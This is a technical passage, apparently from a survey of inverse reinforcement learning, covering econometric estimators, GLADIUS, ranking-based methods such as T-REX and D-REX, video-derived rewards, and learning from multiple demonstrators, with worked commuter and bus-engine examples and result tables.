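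4. Choose $\theta$ to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions under $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\theta\cdot\psi(s,a)+e(s,a)\big)$.

Steps 2 and 3 solve linear equations once, and step 4 is an ordinary logit regression. Step 1 is the weakness. An action that appears once in ten records has a poorly estimated log probability, and one that never appears has no finite estimate.

Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduce this problem in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* by repeating the procedure. They use the estimated $\theta$ to compute new choice probabilities, return to step 2 and continue until nothing changes. If the process converges, it gives the same estimate as Rust's algorithm applied to the likelihood of the actions, with fewer policy evaluations. In large samples, errors in the initial probabilities stop affecting the precision of $\theta$, because a small change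 to an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its value.

Su and Judd (2012) instead treated the Q-values as extra unknowns and the soft Bellman equation as a constraint. They reported that this was much faster than Rust's algorithm. Rust and his coauthors later attributed the gap to the slow inner solver that Su and Judd had used for his algorithm. When they replaced that solver with Newton's method, the two approaches took roughly the same time.

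### The anchor assumption

Choice frequencies give only differences between Q-values, so one number is missing in each state. Economists often supply it with an anchor action $a_s$, whose reward they assume they know in every state. Since $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the soft values then satisfy

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_s\big],$$

and each remaining reward is $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$.

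In the small bus example, suppose the analyst knows that a replacement costs 2. The first equation gives a value of about $-4.0$ for a new engine and $-4.7$ for a worn one, and the second returns the true running costs of 0 and 1.

Now suppose the analyst doesn't know the price and normalises the reward for keeping an engine to zero in both states. The same equations then imply that replacing a new engine costs 1.1 and replacing a worn one costs 0.1. These rewards reproduce the records perfectly but don't always predict well.

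| Change | Worn engines replaced, true rewards | Worn engines replaced, wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 41% |
| Replacement becomes cheaper by 1 | 61% | 61% |
| Kept new engines stay new half the time | 47% | 38% |

The wrong rewards differ from the true ones by potential shaping, which doesn't affect predicted behavior while the transitions stay the same. Subtracting a fixed sum from the price preserves this relation, so the second row is correct. Halving the price would break it, because that would subtract 0.05 from a price of 0.1 but 1 from a price of 2. More durable engines change the transitions, and the prediction then moves in the wrong direction. Under the wrong anchor, a worn engine costs no more to run than a new one and is cheaper to replace, so the manager appears to prefer owning worn engines.

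Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Without any restriction, the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ fits any softmax policy $\pi$, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that min-max IRL over rewards of this form is the same optimisation problem as behavioural cloning. An analyst with a fixed dataset and no outside knowledge of the reward therefore gains nothing from using IRL instead of copying the policy.

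An analyst can also supply that knowledge by assuming a reward function with few parameters, as Rust did, or by observing the same agent in a second environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that if the transitions in the two environments differ sufficiently, these observations determine the reward up to a constant.

### Where the records run out

An anchor does not help in states the demonstrator never visited, because the equations require choice probabilities and transitions there. Kang and colleagues therefore define the problem only over the states she reaches. Softmax choice implies that every action in those states eventually occurs, but a finite dataset can still miss some. Suppose a free ferry also runs to the commuter's office and she never takes it. Without a timetable, the analyst can't tell whether she dislikes ferries or this one is slow.

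A neural network will assign the ferry a reward anyway, and a planner will exploit that reward if it is too high. The usual remedy is pessimism. The analyst fits a model of the transitions, often called a world model, and lowers the value of actions whose outcomes the model predicts with little confidence. CLARE, an offline IRL algorithm (Yue and colleagues, 2023), applies this pessimism to the learned reward. An offline method by Zeng and colleagues (2023) applies it to the planning problem and fits the reward by maximum likelihood. Kang and colleagues describe Zeng's method as a conservative version of Hotz and Miller's estimator. They note that its guarantee of finding the best reward covers only linear rewards, and that the data needed to learn a world model can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

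Pessimism suits an analyst who wants a safe policy, but it is less suitable for explaining behaviour, because a low value for the ferry may reflect only the analyst's ignorance.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define an inner set of rewards that fit the behaviour whatever the unobserved transitions are, and an outer set of rewards that fit it for at least one possibility. Suppose the commuter always takes the motorway and dislikes driving time and ferry time equally. The ferry would take between 15 and 60 minutes. The outer set requires only $w_2\le w_1$, as before. The inner set must allow for a free 15-minute crossing, so it requires $w_2\le-0.5\,w_1$, which means that she likes tolls. The gap between the two sets shows how much the inferred rewards depend on the missing timetable.

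### Estimating without a transition model

Several recent estimators use the recorded next states directly instead of a transition model. They combine the economists' formulas with value-learning techniques from reinforcement learning.

Adusumilli and Eckardt, in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019), keep Hotz and Miller's procedure but change steps 2 and 3. They approximate the successor feature $\psi_k$ as a weighted sum $\omega_k\cdot\rho(s,a)$ of chosen basis functions $\rho$, and compute the weights from consecutive records $(s,a,s',a')$:

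$$\omega_k=\Big[\sum\rho(s,a)\big(\rho(s,a)-\gamma\rho(s',a')\big)^\top\Big]^{-1}\sum\rho(s,a)\,\phi_k(s,a).$$

The same calculation gives $e(s,a)$, and a logit regression gives $\theta$. A final step adjusts the regression's gradient so that small errors in $\psi$ and $e$ have no first-order effect on the estimate.

This method is less efficient than full maximum likelihood when the analyst has the right parametric model of the transitions. Adusumilli and Eckardt argue that their method outperforms maximum likelihood as that model becomes richer, and they conjecture that no estimator can do better when the transitions are unknown. For rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, they replace the linear formula with repeated rounds of prediction. Kang and colleagues warn that such procedures can diverge even with unlimited data.

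*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes its name from a still simpler recipe. The underlying condition, as Rawat and Rust describe it, is weaker than an anchor: some known policy $\mu$ must earn an average reward of zero in every state. Averaging the reward formula over $\mu$ gives

$$V(s)=\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\Big(-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\Big).$$

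Once a classifier has estimated $\pi$, the equation is linear in $V$, and the analyst can solve it by repeatedly regressing the current estimate of $V(s')$ on the state and action. With exact regressions, each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so when $\gamma = 0.9$, reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 rounds. The data must also cover the actions that $\mu$ takes, and a wrong $\mu$ causes the same problem as a wrong anchor.

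### GLADIUS

Kang and colleagues' own algorithm, GLADIUS, trains a Q-function to predict the recorded actions and to satisfy the soft Bellman equation at the anchor action. The second aim raises a difficulty. The Bellman equation concerns the average of $V(s')$, but each record shows only one next state. Squaring the error on single records gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q)^2\big]=\big(r+\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-Q\big)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}[V(s')].$$

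If the next state has value 3 or $-3$ with equal probability and $\gamma=0.95$, the last term is about 8.1 even when $Q$ is exactly right. Training would reduce this term by making all states look equally valuable.

GLADIUS removes this term with a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, which learns to predict $V(s')$. The full problem is

$$\min_Q\max_\zeta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf{1}_{a=a_s}\Big\{\big(r+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2-\gamma^2\big(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a)\big)^2\Big\}\Big],$$

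where $\pi_Q$ is the softmax of $Q$ and $V_Q$ is its log-sum-exp. The algorithm alternates two steps:

1. Move $\zeta$ a little closer to the values of the recorded next states.
2. Hold $\zeta$ fixed, move $Q$ a little way down the gradient of the objective, and return to step 1.

The final reward estimate is $\hat r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\zeta(s,a)$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recovers the reward only for state-action pairs that the data support. When transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the second network is unnecessary.

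Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS converges to the true Q-function, although the objective is not convex. With suitable step sizes, the error over the demonstrator's state-action pairs after $T$ steps on $N$ records is at most of order $T^{-1/4}+N^{-1/2}$. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true Q-function and that its outputs at all the evaluated state-action pairs can be adjusted independently, which requires at least as many parameters as pairs.

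The test used simulated data from a bus-engine problem with 20 mileage levels, a running cost equal to the mileage level and a replacement cost of 5. The figures are average percentage errors in the recovered rewards. The first two methods were given the exact transition probabilities and the linear form of the reward. SAmQ groups similar states to reduce the computation needed for planning.

| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
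|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's algorithm | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Zeng and colleagues' offline method | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GLADIUS | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| SAmQ | 4.92 | 1.55 | out of memory |
| IQ-Learn | 114.13 | 112.98 | 119.18 |
| Behavioural cloning | 80.55 | 72.17 | 46.45 |

Surprisingly, GLADIUS beats methods that are given more information about the problem. Kang and colleagues explain that most records come from low mileages, where the network fits slightly better than the estimated straight line. The comparison also isn't quite even, because GLADIUS takes the anchor's true reward as an input, while Rust's algorithm had to estimate both costs.

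The average error also hides a weakness that matters for prediction. In the run with 1,000 buses, the recovered reward for running an engine at mileage 10, which never appeared in the tabulated data, was $-9.36$ against a true $-10$, while Rust's algorithm gave $-10.12$. If a price rise made managers keep their engines longer, Rust's straight line would predict better. The large errors for IQ-Learn and behavioral cloning are less informative, since neither method uses an anchor to fix the reward.

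In a harder test, Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state. With 1,000 buses, the error rose from 0.52% to 11.35%, which is impressive for a problem with about $10^{130}$ possible states. But the added variables affected neither rewards nor transitions, so the test mainly shows whether the network can ignore noise. The convergence theorem does not cover this case either. The Q-network had two hidden layers of ten units, which gives roughly 1,150 parameters if each variable enters as one number. The training data involve about 160,000 state-action pairs.

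Kang and colleagues also argue that copying a policy is strictly easier than recovering a reward, so cloning should do better when imitation is the only goal. Their results only partly support this. On the Lunar Lander control task, cloning did better with seven demonstrations (106% of the demonstrator's score, against 101% for GLADIUS), but GLADIUS did better with one or three.

Estimators that work without a transition model still need assumptions about beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that they presume rational expectations, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs about what follows each action match the records. In the two-state bus example, suppose half of the new engines that are kept stay new, but the manager thinks they all wear out within a month. An analyst who knows the replacement price would then infer that running a new engine costs about 0.3, when it costs nothing. The new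 methods also save less work in prediction than in estimation. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm can find the new policy from the old transitions if only the reward changes, as with a subsidy, but the analyst needs a transition model if the transitions change.

### Predictions checked against experiments

The best test of a recovered reward is to predict the effect of a change absent from the data, and then make the change. Todd and Wolpin (2006) did this with a randomised programme in Mexico that paid poor families whose children attended school. They estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling and fertility from data in which no family had been offered the payments. Children's potential wages did vary in the data, and because a child at school gives up a wage, the model could treat a subsidy much like a fall in that wage.

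Rawat and Rust report that the model accurately predicted how the programme changed behaviour. Randomisation strengthens the test because it makes the treated and untreated families comparable, so a wrong prediction would be hard to explain away.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, studied how readers decide, episode by episode, whether to continue a serialised story. They used adversarial IRL with neural networks, included each chapter's text in the state, and allowed readers to differ in ways the data don't show. As the anchor, they used the option to stop reading, which they assumed has zero reward and ends the process. Rawat and Rust cite this study and Todd and Wolpin's as accurately predicting a treatment group's behaviour in a field experiment, but give no error figures for either.

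Lee and colleagues then simulated other pricing rules. Letting readers wait for free access helped those most willing to pay get through weaker episodes and could increase their later purchases. Charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free kept more readers and raised revenue.

These simulations depend on the anchor to different degrees. Setting the reward for stopping to zero means assuming that abandoning a story at a cliffhanger feels the same as abandoning it at a dull point. As in the bus example, if this assumption is wrong, predictions about a fixed change in price would not be affected. Predictions about free access after a wait could be distorted, because waiting changes what follows each choice.

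## Ranked, suboptimal and action-free demonstrations

Most of the methods so far look for a reward under which the demonstrations score well, so a policy trained on that reward is usually about as good as the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire's MWAL could outperform the demonstrator, but only because the user specified which features were good. A ranking is often easier to supply, since someone who plays a game badly can still tell which of two attempts went better.

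### Learning from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). It trains a network $r_\theta(s)$ to give the better trajectory in each pair the higher total reward. Write $R_\theta(\tau)$ for the sum of these rewards over the states of a trajectory $\tau$. If $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the loss is

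$$L(\theta)=\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\Big(1+e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)-R_\theta(\tau_j)}\Big).$$

Each term is the negative log of the probability that the softmax choice rule gives to the better trajectory. For paired comparisons, this rule is called the Bradley–Terry model. A reward of zero everywhere gives a loss of $\log2\approx0.69$ per pair, while a lead of 1 for the better trajectory cuts the loss to 0.31, so the zero reward is no longer a solution. Learning the reward is a classification problem with no inner loop, and reinforcement learning runs only once, at the end.

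Suppose the commuter ranks the motorway above the back road and the back road above the scenic road. Then $w_1>0$ and $w_2<w_1$. This excludes the weights $(-1,-3)$, which were possible when we knew only that the motorway was best. If both weights lie between $-1$ and 1, the full ranking leaves 37.5% of the square of possible weights, compared with 42.5% when we know only the best road.

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from a partly trained agent and ranked them by true score. They trained the network on pairs of short clips (6,000 pairs for most games) and hid the score and number of lives so that the network couldn't use them. The table gives the best of three training runs.

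| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

On simulated robots, performance was measured by distance travelled. On Hopper, the best run in the worst set of demonstrations reached 3.7. T-REX reached 15.1 after learning from that set, close to the 15.9 achieved by training on the true reward. On Half-Cheetah, it reached 143.4 using the best set of demonstrations, in which the longest run was 89.9. On Ant, it reached only 7.3 using the better set, which included a run of 54.6, and its learned reward correlated less well with the true one. The robots also received the simulator's standard penalty for effort, so T-REX did not have to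 learn the whole reward.

Hero requires finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals. T-REX also failed on two similar games when it learned from novice human players. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best demonstration scored 2,600, and 551 on Ms Pacman, where the best scored 1,360. Two of the successes in the table are doubtful evidence that T-REX learned the true reward. In Pong, the network gave higher values to long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the agent found a repeatable trick that happened to score points.

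T-REX assumes that some demonstrations are better than others and that someone can rank them. In Hopper, it tolerated incorrect rankings in up to about 15% of pairs. When paid workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their majority judgements were right between 59% and 88% of the time, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. It scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the judgements were least accurate.

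### Rankings made by adding noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX, a method that removes the need for people to rank demonstrations.

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At level $\eta$, it takes a random action with probability $\eta$.
3. Rank trajectories with less noise above those with more.
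4. Train a reward with the T-REX loss, and then train a policy on that reward.

D-REX relies on the idea that features which become rarer as noise increases are probably ones the demonstrator was trying to achieve. It assumes that her policy is clearly better than random, that more random actions make it worse, and that her own errors resemble a mild form of this noise. If she makes the same wrong turn every day, the policy cloned from her demonstrations makes it too, and noise makes it rarer, so the method treats the wrong turn as something she wanted.

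D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, counting the best of three runs. On Half-Cheetah, it scored 973 after learning from a single demonstration that scored 188. It failed on Pong, and GAIL outscored it on Hopper.

The ranking loss uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, showed that with three trajectories, the loss is lowest when the middle trajectory's total reward is exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same rewards as 0%, 50% and 100%. The proof assumes the three totals can vary independently. A network has to give similar trajectories similar totals, so the distortion should be milder in practice, but the loss still favors even spacing regardless of the actual noise levels.

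Chen and colleagues measured how the true score falls with noise in ten environments and found that an S-shaped curve fits closely. Their method, SSRR (self-supervised reward regression), starts with AIRL, which supplies a rough reward and a policy. It runs the policy at many noise levels, scores the runs with the rough reward, and fits the curve

$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0.$$

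SSRR then trains a new network so that each trajectory's total reward equals $\sigma(\eta)$. This assumes that performance declines along such a curve and that AIRL's rough reward captures the curve's shape. Because AIRL's reward is unreliable away from its final policy, SSRR also adds noise to the policy during AIRL training.

SSRR's rewards had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true reward on three simulated robots. D-REX's correlations were 0.85 on Half-Cheetah, 0.62 on Ant and −0.02 on Hopper. Much of the gain on Hopper came from the data rather than the curve, since D-REX reached 0.88 when given the same noisy AIRL trajectories, and SSRR fell to −0.05 when given D-REX's cloned trajectories. The curve clearly mattered on Ant, where SSRR reached 0.97 and D-REX 0.20 with the noisy AIRL data.

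Policies trained on the SSRR rewards scored roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as much as the demonstrations. But for both methods, Chen and colleagues first chose, from five learned rewards, the one that correlated best with the true reward, which a user without the true reward couldn't do. They also taught a robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five weak demonstrations. The ball's return speed rose by 32% and its downward acceleration, their measure of spin, by 14%. These averages cover only successful strokes, which were 75% of attempts.

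Random noise may miss the moments that matter, and it produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) therefore degraded the trajectories systematically in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, and they report comparable or better reward correlations.

### When extrapolation is justified

Brown, Goo and Niekum give a condition that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is linear in its features, with the absolute values of the weights summing to at most 1, and is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in any state. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learner's policy and the best policy. The learner beats the demonstrator if

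$$J(\pi^*)-J(\text{demonstrations})>\Delta+\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is return under the true reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the last term is 10, which is a tenth of the largest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A poor demonstrator therefore leaves more room for error. But the condition is hard to use, because it requires the learner to be close to the best policy already and $\epsilon$ covers states that nobody has visited.

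A more practical test is whether the demonstrations varied in the respects that matter. Suppose a driver knows only the back road and the scenic road, and ranks the back road higher. We can infer that she dislikes long drives, but not how she feels about tolls, since neither road has one. A method that prefers small weights would set her toll weight to zero and send her onto the motorway. That suits our commuter, who would pay a toll to save ten minutes, but not someone who minds a toll more than ten extra minutes of driving.

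Trajectory length is a common confounder. In many games, better players last longer, so a reward for staying alive fits the ranking. T-REX and D-REX also squash their Atari rewards into the range from 0 to 1 before training the policy, which gives them the same survival bias as GAIL. Brown, Goo and Niekum tested this by training an agent with a reward of 1 per step. It beat the best demonstration in three of seven games, including Beam Rider, where it scored 5,584 to D-REX's 7,220. In Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can survive by doing nothing, it scored 0 and 1, so D-REX had learned more than survival in those games. D-REX still needed some do-nothing trajectories at the bottom of the ranking, because without them agents sometimes stayed at the start screen collecting small rewards.

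*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) uses a Bayesian version of T-REX. In its Beam Rider experiments, a policy that did nothing for almost 100,000 steps had the highest average predicted return, even though it scored 0.

More comparisons do not necessarily help. In theory, about seven random comparisons eliminate 99% of the wrong weights for a linear reward, because each one halves the possibilities. But Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used 52,326 comparisons in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, generating them by adding noise to a trained policy, much as D-REX does. The learned rewards predicted unseen comparisons well but still produced bad policies.

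| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth rather than a smaller absolute distance, and the robot tried to move the spoon behind the patient's head. The learned rewards scored these bad policies above the policies trained on the true reward, so the rewards were at fault, not the reinforcement learning. Removing irrelevant inputs helped greatly in the reaching task. Asking people to give a reason for each comparison, for example that the robot picked up the large box, may also help. With this method, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented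 Preference Feedback* (2026) reports significantly less confusion of this kind.

### Failures and known shortfalls

Some datasets label demonstrations as successes or failures instead of ranking them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extends maximum entropy IRL to such data. The learned policy matches the feature expectations of the successful demonstrations while differing from those of the failed ones. This requires correct labels, a reward that is linear in known features, and features that capture what went wrong. If the commuter's failed trips all happened in the rain and rain is not a feature, the method will wrongly attribute the failures to the road.

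An analyst may also know roughly how good each demonstrator is. Poiani and colleagues (2024) proved that adding suboptimal demonstrators to an optimal one shrinks the set of rewards that fit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, a preprint from May, dropped the optimal one. For each demonstrator $k$ with policy $\pi_k$, the analyst declares a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far her return falls short of the best possible, and keeps every reward $r$ that satisfies

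$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\qquad\text{for all }k.$$

With one demonstrator and $\epsilon_k=0$, this is the usual optimality condition. The constraints are linear when the values are included as extra unknowns, so a linear programme can search the set. The scale of the reward must be fixed for the bounds to be meaningful.

Suppose two drivers share the same dislike of driving time and of tolls, but their dislike of tolls is unknown. The toll motorway is ten minutes faster than the free back road. One driver always takes the back road and the other always takes the motorway, and we assume that each loses at most the equivalent of five minutes compared with her best route. The first driver's choice implies that the toll is equivalent to at least 5 minutes of driving, because otherwise the motorway would be more than five minutes better. The second driver's choice implies that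 it is equivalent to at most 15. If the toll is really equivalent to 20 minutes, the second driver loses ten minutes a trip, so the assumed bound is false and the method rules out the true value.

Assuming that the bounds never do this, Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires that the demonstrators' shortfalls rule out each seriously wrong reward and that the declared bounds are close to the actual shortfalls.

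They tested the second case on a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, understandably, because that method fits the pooled behaviour and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given shortcut. The test suits the new method because the demonstrators make different mistakes. If they all missed the same shortcut, the demonstrations would contain no evidence that it was worth taking.

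The practical difficulty is choosing the bounds. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but they offer no guarantee that this works.

### Demonstrations without actions

A film of someone cooking doesn't record her actions, such as the forces she applies with her hands. T-REX can use such data because its reward depends only on states. Torabi, Warnell and Stone developed two other approaches in 2018, one of which is behavioural cloning from observation. The learner first experiments in the environment and trains a model to infer which action led from one state to the next. It then uses this model to fill in the actions missing from the demonstrations, and clones them. The model's accuracy depends on the learner's own experience, and a learner that acts at random may never reach the states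 in the film.

Their second method, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, changes GAIL's discriminator so that it classifies pairs of successive states:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,s')]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,s'))].$$

At the commuter's roundabout, this approach rewards moving from the junction onto the motorway, whichever exit leads there. Its reward would therefore still be correct if the exits were swapped, unlike the IQ-Learn reward. But as with GAIL, the reward becomes flat once the learner matches the demonstrator. The learner must also be able to make the same transitions as the demonstrator, which a robot gripper can't do if the demonstration is a film of a human hand.

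### Rewards from progress in a video

Demonstrators with different bodies can pass through the same stages of a task. *XIRL* (Zakka et al., 2021) trains a network to turn each video frame into a vector that represents progress. Training takes a frame from one video, finds its nearest match in a second video, and then finds that match's nearest match in the first. The loss is low when this last frame is the one it started from. If the videos show different bodies, the stage of the task helps with the matching, but details of the body don't. The reward for a new frame is minus the distance between its vector and the average vector of the videos' final frames.

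The main test used a simulated task in which an agent, either a gripper or a short, medium or long stick, sweeps three objects into a goal zone. A long stick can sweep all three at once, while a short one has to make several trips. The learned reward worked for agents that appeared in the training videos and for agents that didn't. When the demonstrations were videos of people, a simulated robot arm learned from fewer trials than with earlier methods.

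Raw frames also contain much that is irrelevant to the task. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar and colleagues, 2022) first converts each frame into a graph of objects and their relations, which discards texture and background. This method handled varied videos better and outperformed a hand-written reward on a real pushing task, but it needs a detector that finds the right objects. *VIP* (Ma and colleagues, 2022) instead pretrains a network on a large collection of everyday human video and uses distance to a goal image as the reward for new robot tasks. This avoids collecting videos of each task, but someone has to supply the goal image.

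### How video rewards fail

Any signal that changes steadily during every video can be mistaken for progress. If the commuter's dashboard camera films the clock, a network can match frames using the time shown, and an agent trained on the result could earn reward by waiting in a lay-by. Moving the camera causes a similar problem because it can alter the vector as much as doing the task does. Sermanet and colleagues (2018) addressed this by filming from several cameras at once and training the network to give similar vectors to frames from the same moment and different vectors to frames from different moments. This helps only with the kinds of variation the cameras captured.

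Large pretrained models can take the same shortcut. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that a vision-language model estimated progress poorly when given frames in their original order, apparently because it relied on the order itself. Shuffling the frames made it use their content.

States that only look finished are harder to handle. A gripper can hide whether it is holding the cup, and a door can be shut without being latched. These cases score as nearly complete when progress is measured by distance to a final frame, and training on videos of successful attempts doesn't teach the network to distinguish them from success. *ReWiND* (2025) describes a reward model that also trains on successful robot videos with sections played backwards, which show progress being undone. A reversed video can show a cup leaving the hand, but a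 door closing without latching will appear in the training data only if someone filmed that failure.

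## Several tasks and several agents

Most of the methods so far assume that a single reward explains all the demonstrations. But demonstrations often come from people who want different things, or whose choices depend on what others do.

### Two drivers in one record

Suppose two drivers share a car. Both have a time weight of 1 in the commuter's reward, but one doesn't mind tolls ($w_2=0$) and the other would drive an extra thirty minutes to avoid a toll ($w_2=3$). Under softmax choice, their trips divide as follows.

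| Driver | Motorway | Back road | Scenic road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to tolls | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| Hates tolls | 10% | 74% | 16% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 39% | 49% | 11% |

Maximum entropy IRL on the pooled trips gives $w_1=1$ and $w_2=1.23$, so a toll appears to be worth 12.3 minutes, which is wrong for both drivers. This reward reproduces the pooled percentages exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. If the toll doubles, the pooled reward predicts that 16% of trips will use the motorway. The true figure would be 35%, because the indifferent driver would use the motorway as often as before.

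Babeş-Vroman and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, separate such drivers with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden labels. Start with a guess at $K$ rewards $\theta_k$ and at the share $\rho_k$ of demonstrations that each one produced. Then alternate two steps:

1. For each demonstration $\tau_i$, compute the probability that reward $k$ produced it, $z_{ik}=\rho_kP(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)\big/\sum_j\rho_jP(\tau_i\mid\theta_j)$.
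2. Refit each reward by IRL, giving demonstration $i$ the weight $z_{ik}$, set $\rho_k$ to the average of $z_{ik}$, and return to step 1.

If each refit is exact, the likelihood never decreases between rounds, but the procedure can converge to a poor local maximum, and the user has to choose $K$. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used the procedure to learn driving preferences in a simple highway simulator.

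Each demonstration must contain enough choices to show which agent produced it. Under the true rewards, the probability that the indifferent driver produced the demonstration is 87% for a single motorway trip and 99.9% for a week with four motorway trips and one on the back road. If the records list single trips without showing which ones belong together, clustering can't separate the drivers here, because one reward already fits all the trips perfectly.

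### Borrowing from related tasks

Learning separate rewards takes more data, since each is fitted to only some of the demonstrations. *Bayesian Multitask Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) reduces the amount needed by giving all the rewards a shared prior and learning that prior from the demonstrations. Suppose earlier drivers' toll weights average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The commuter's ten trips gave an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of 1.16, and combining the two gives 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.46. With a thousand trips in the same proportions, the combined estimate would be 0.73, because the prior matters less as she makes more trips.

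Meta-learning trains on many tasks so that a new one needs few demonstrations. Xu and colleagues (2019) learn a starting point for a neural reward. They choose initial parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big),$$

where the two losses come from different demonstrations of task $i$. The best starting point need not suit any task itself, as long as one gradient step from it does. They used this to learn rewards for new tasks from images.

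Another paper from 2019, *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, instead gives the reward network an extra input that represents the task. A second network infers this input from a demonstration, and the training objective for both networks favours behaviour that depends on it. At test time, one demonstration is enough to pick a reward. In the shared-car example, the extra input would represent who is driving. After one motorway trip, the model would predict that this driver uses the motorway 60% of the time if the toll doubles, compared with 16% under the pooled reward.

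When tasks arrive one after another, the learner can store what they have in common. In *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018) write the reward weights for task $t$ as $\theta_t=Ls_t$, where the columns of $L$ are patterns of weights shared across tasks and $s_t$ selects a few of them. With fifty features and four patterns, a new task requires estimating four numbers instead of fifty. Each task also updates $L$, which can improve the reward estimates for earlier tasks. They tested the method on grid and highway-driving tasks. If a new task needs weights that the stored patterns can't produce, the learner has to add to $L$ from that task's own data.

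### One demonstrator in several environments

In the opposite case, the observer watches one person with one reward in different environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result on identifying a reward from two environments applies here, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) simplified its conditions. Those results assume that the observer knows the person's policy in each environment, so they don't show how many demonstrations the observer needs or which environments to use.

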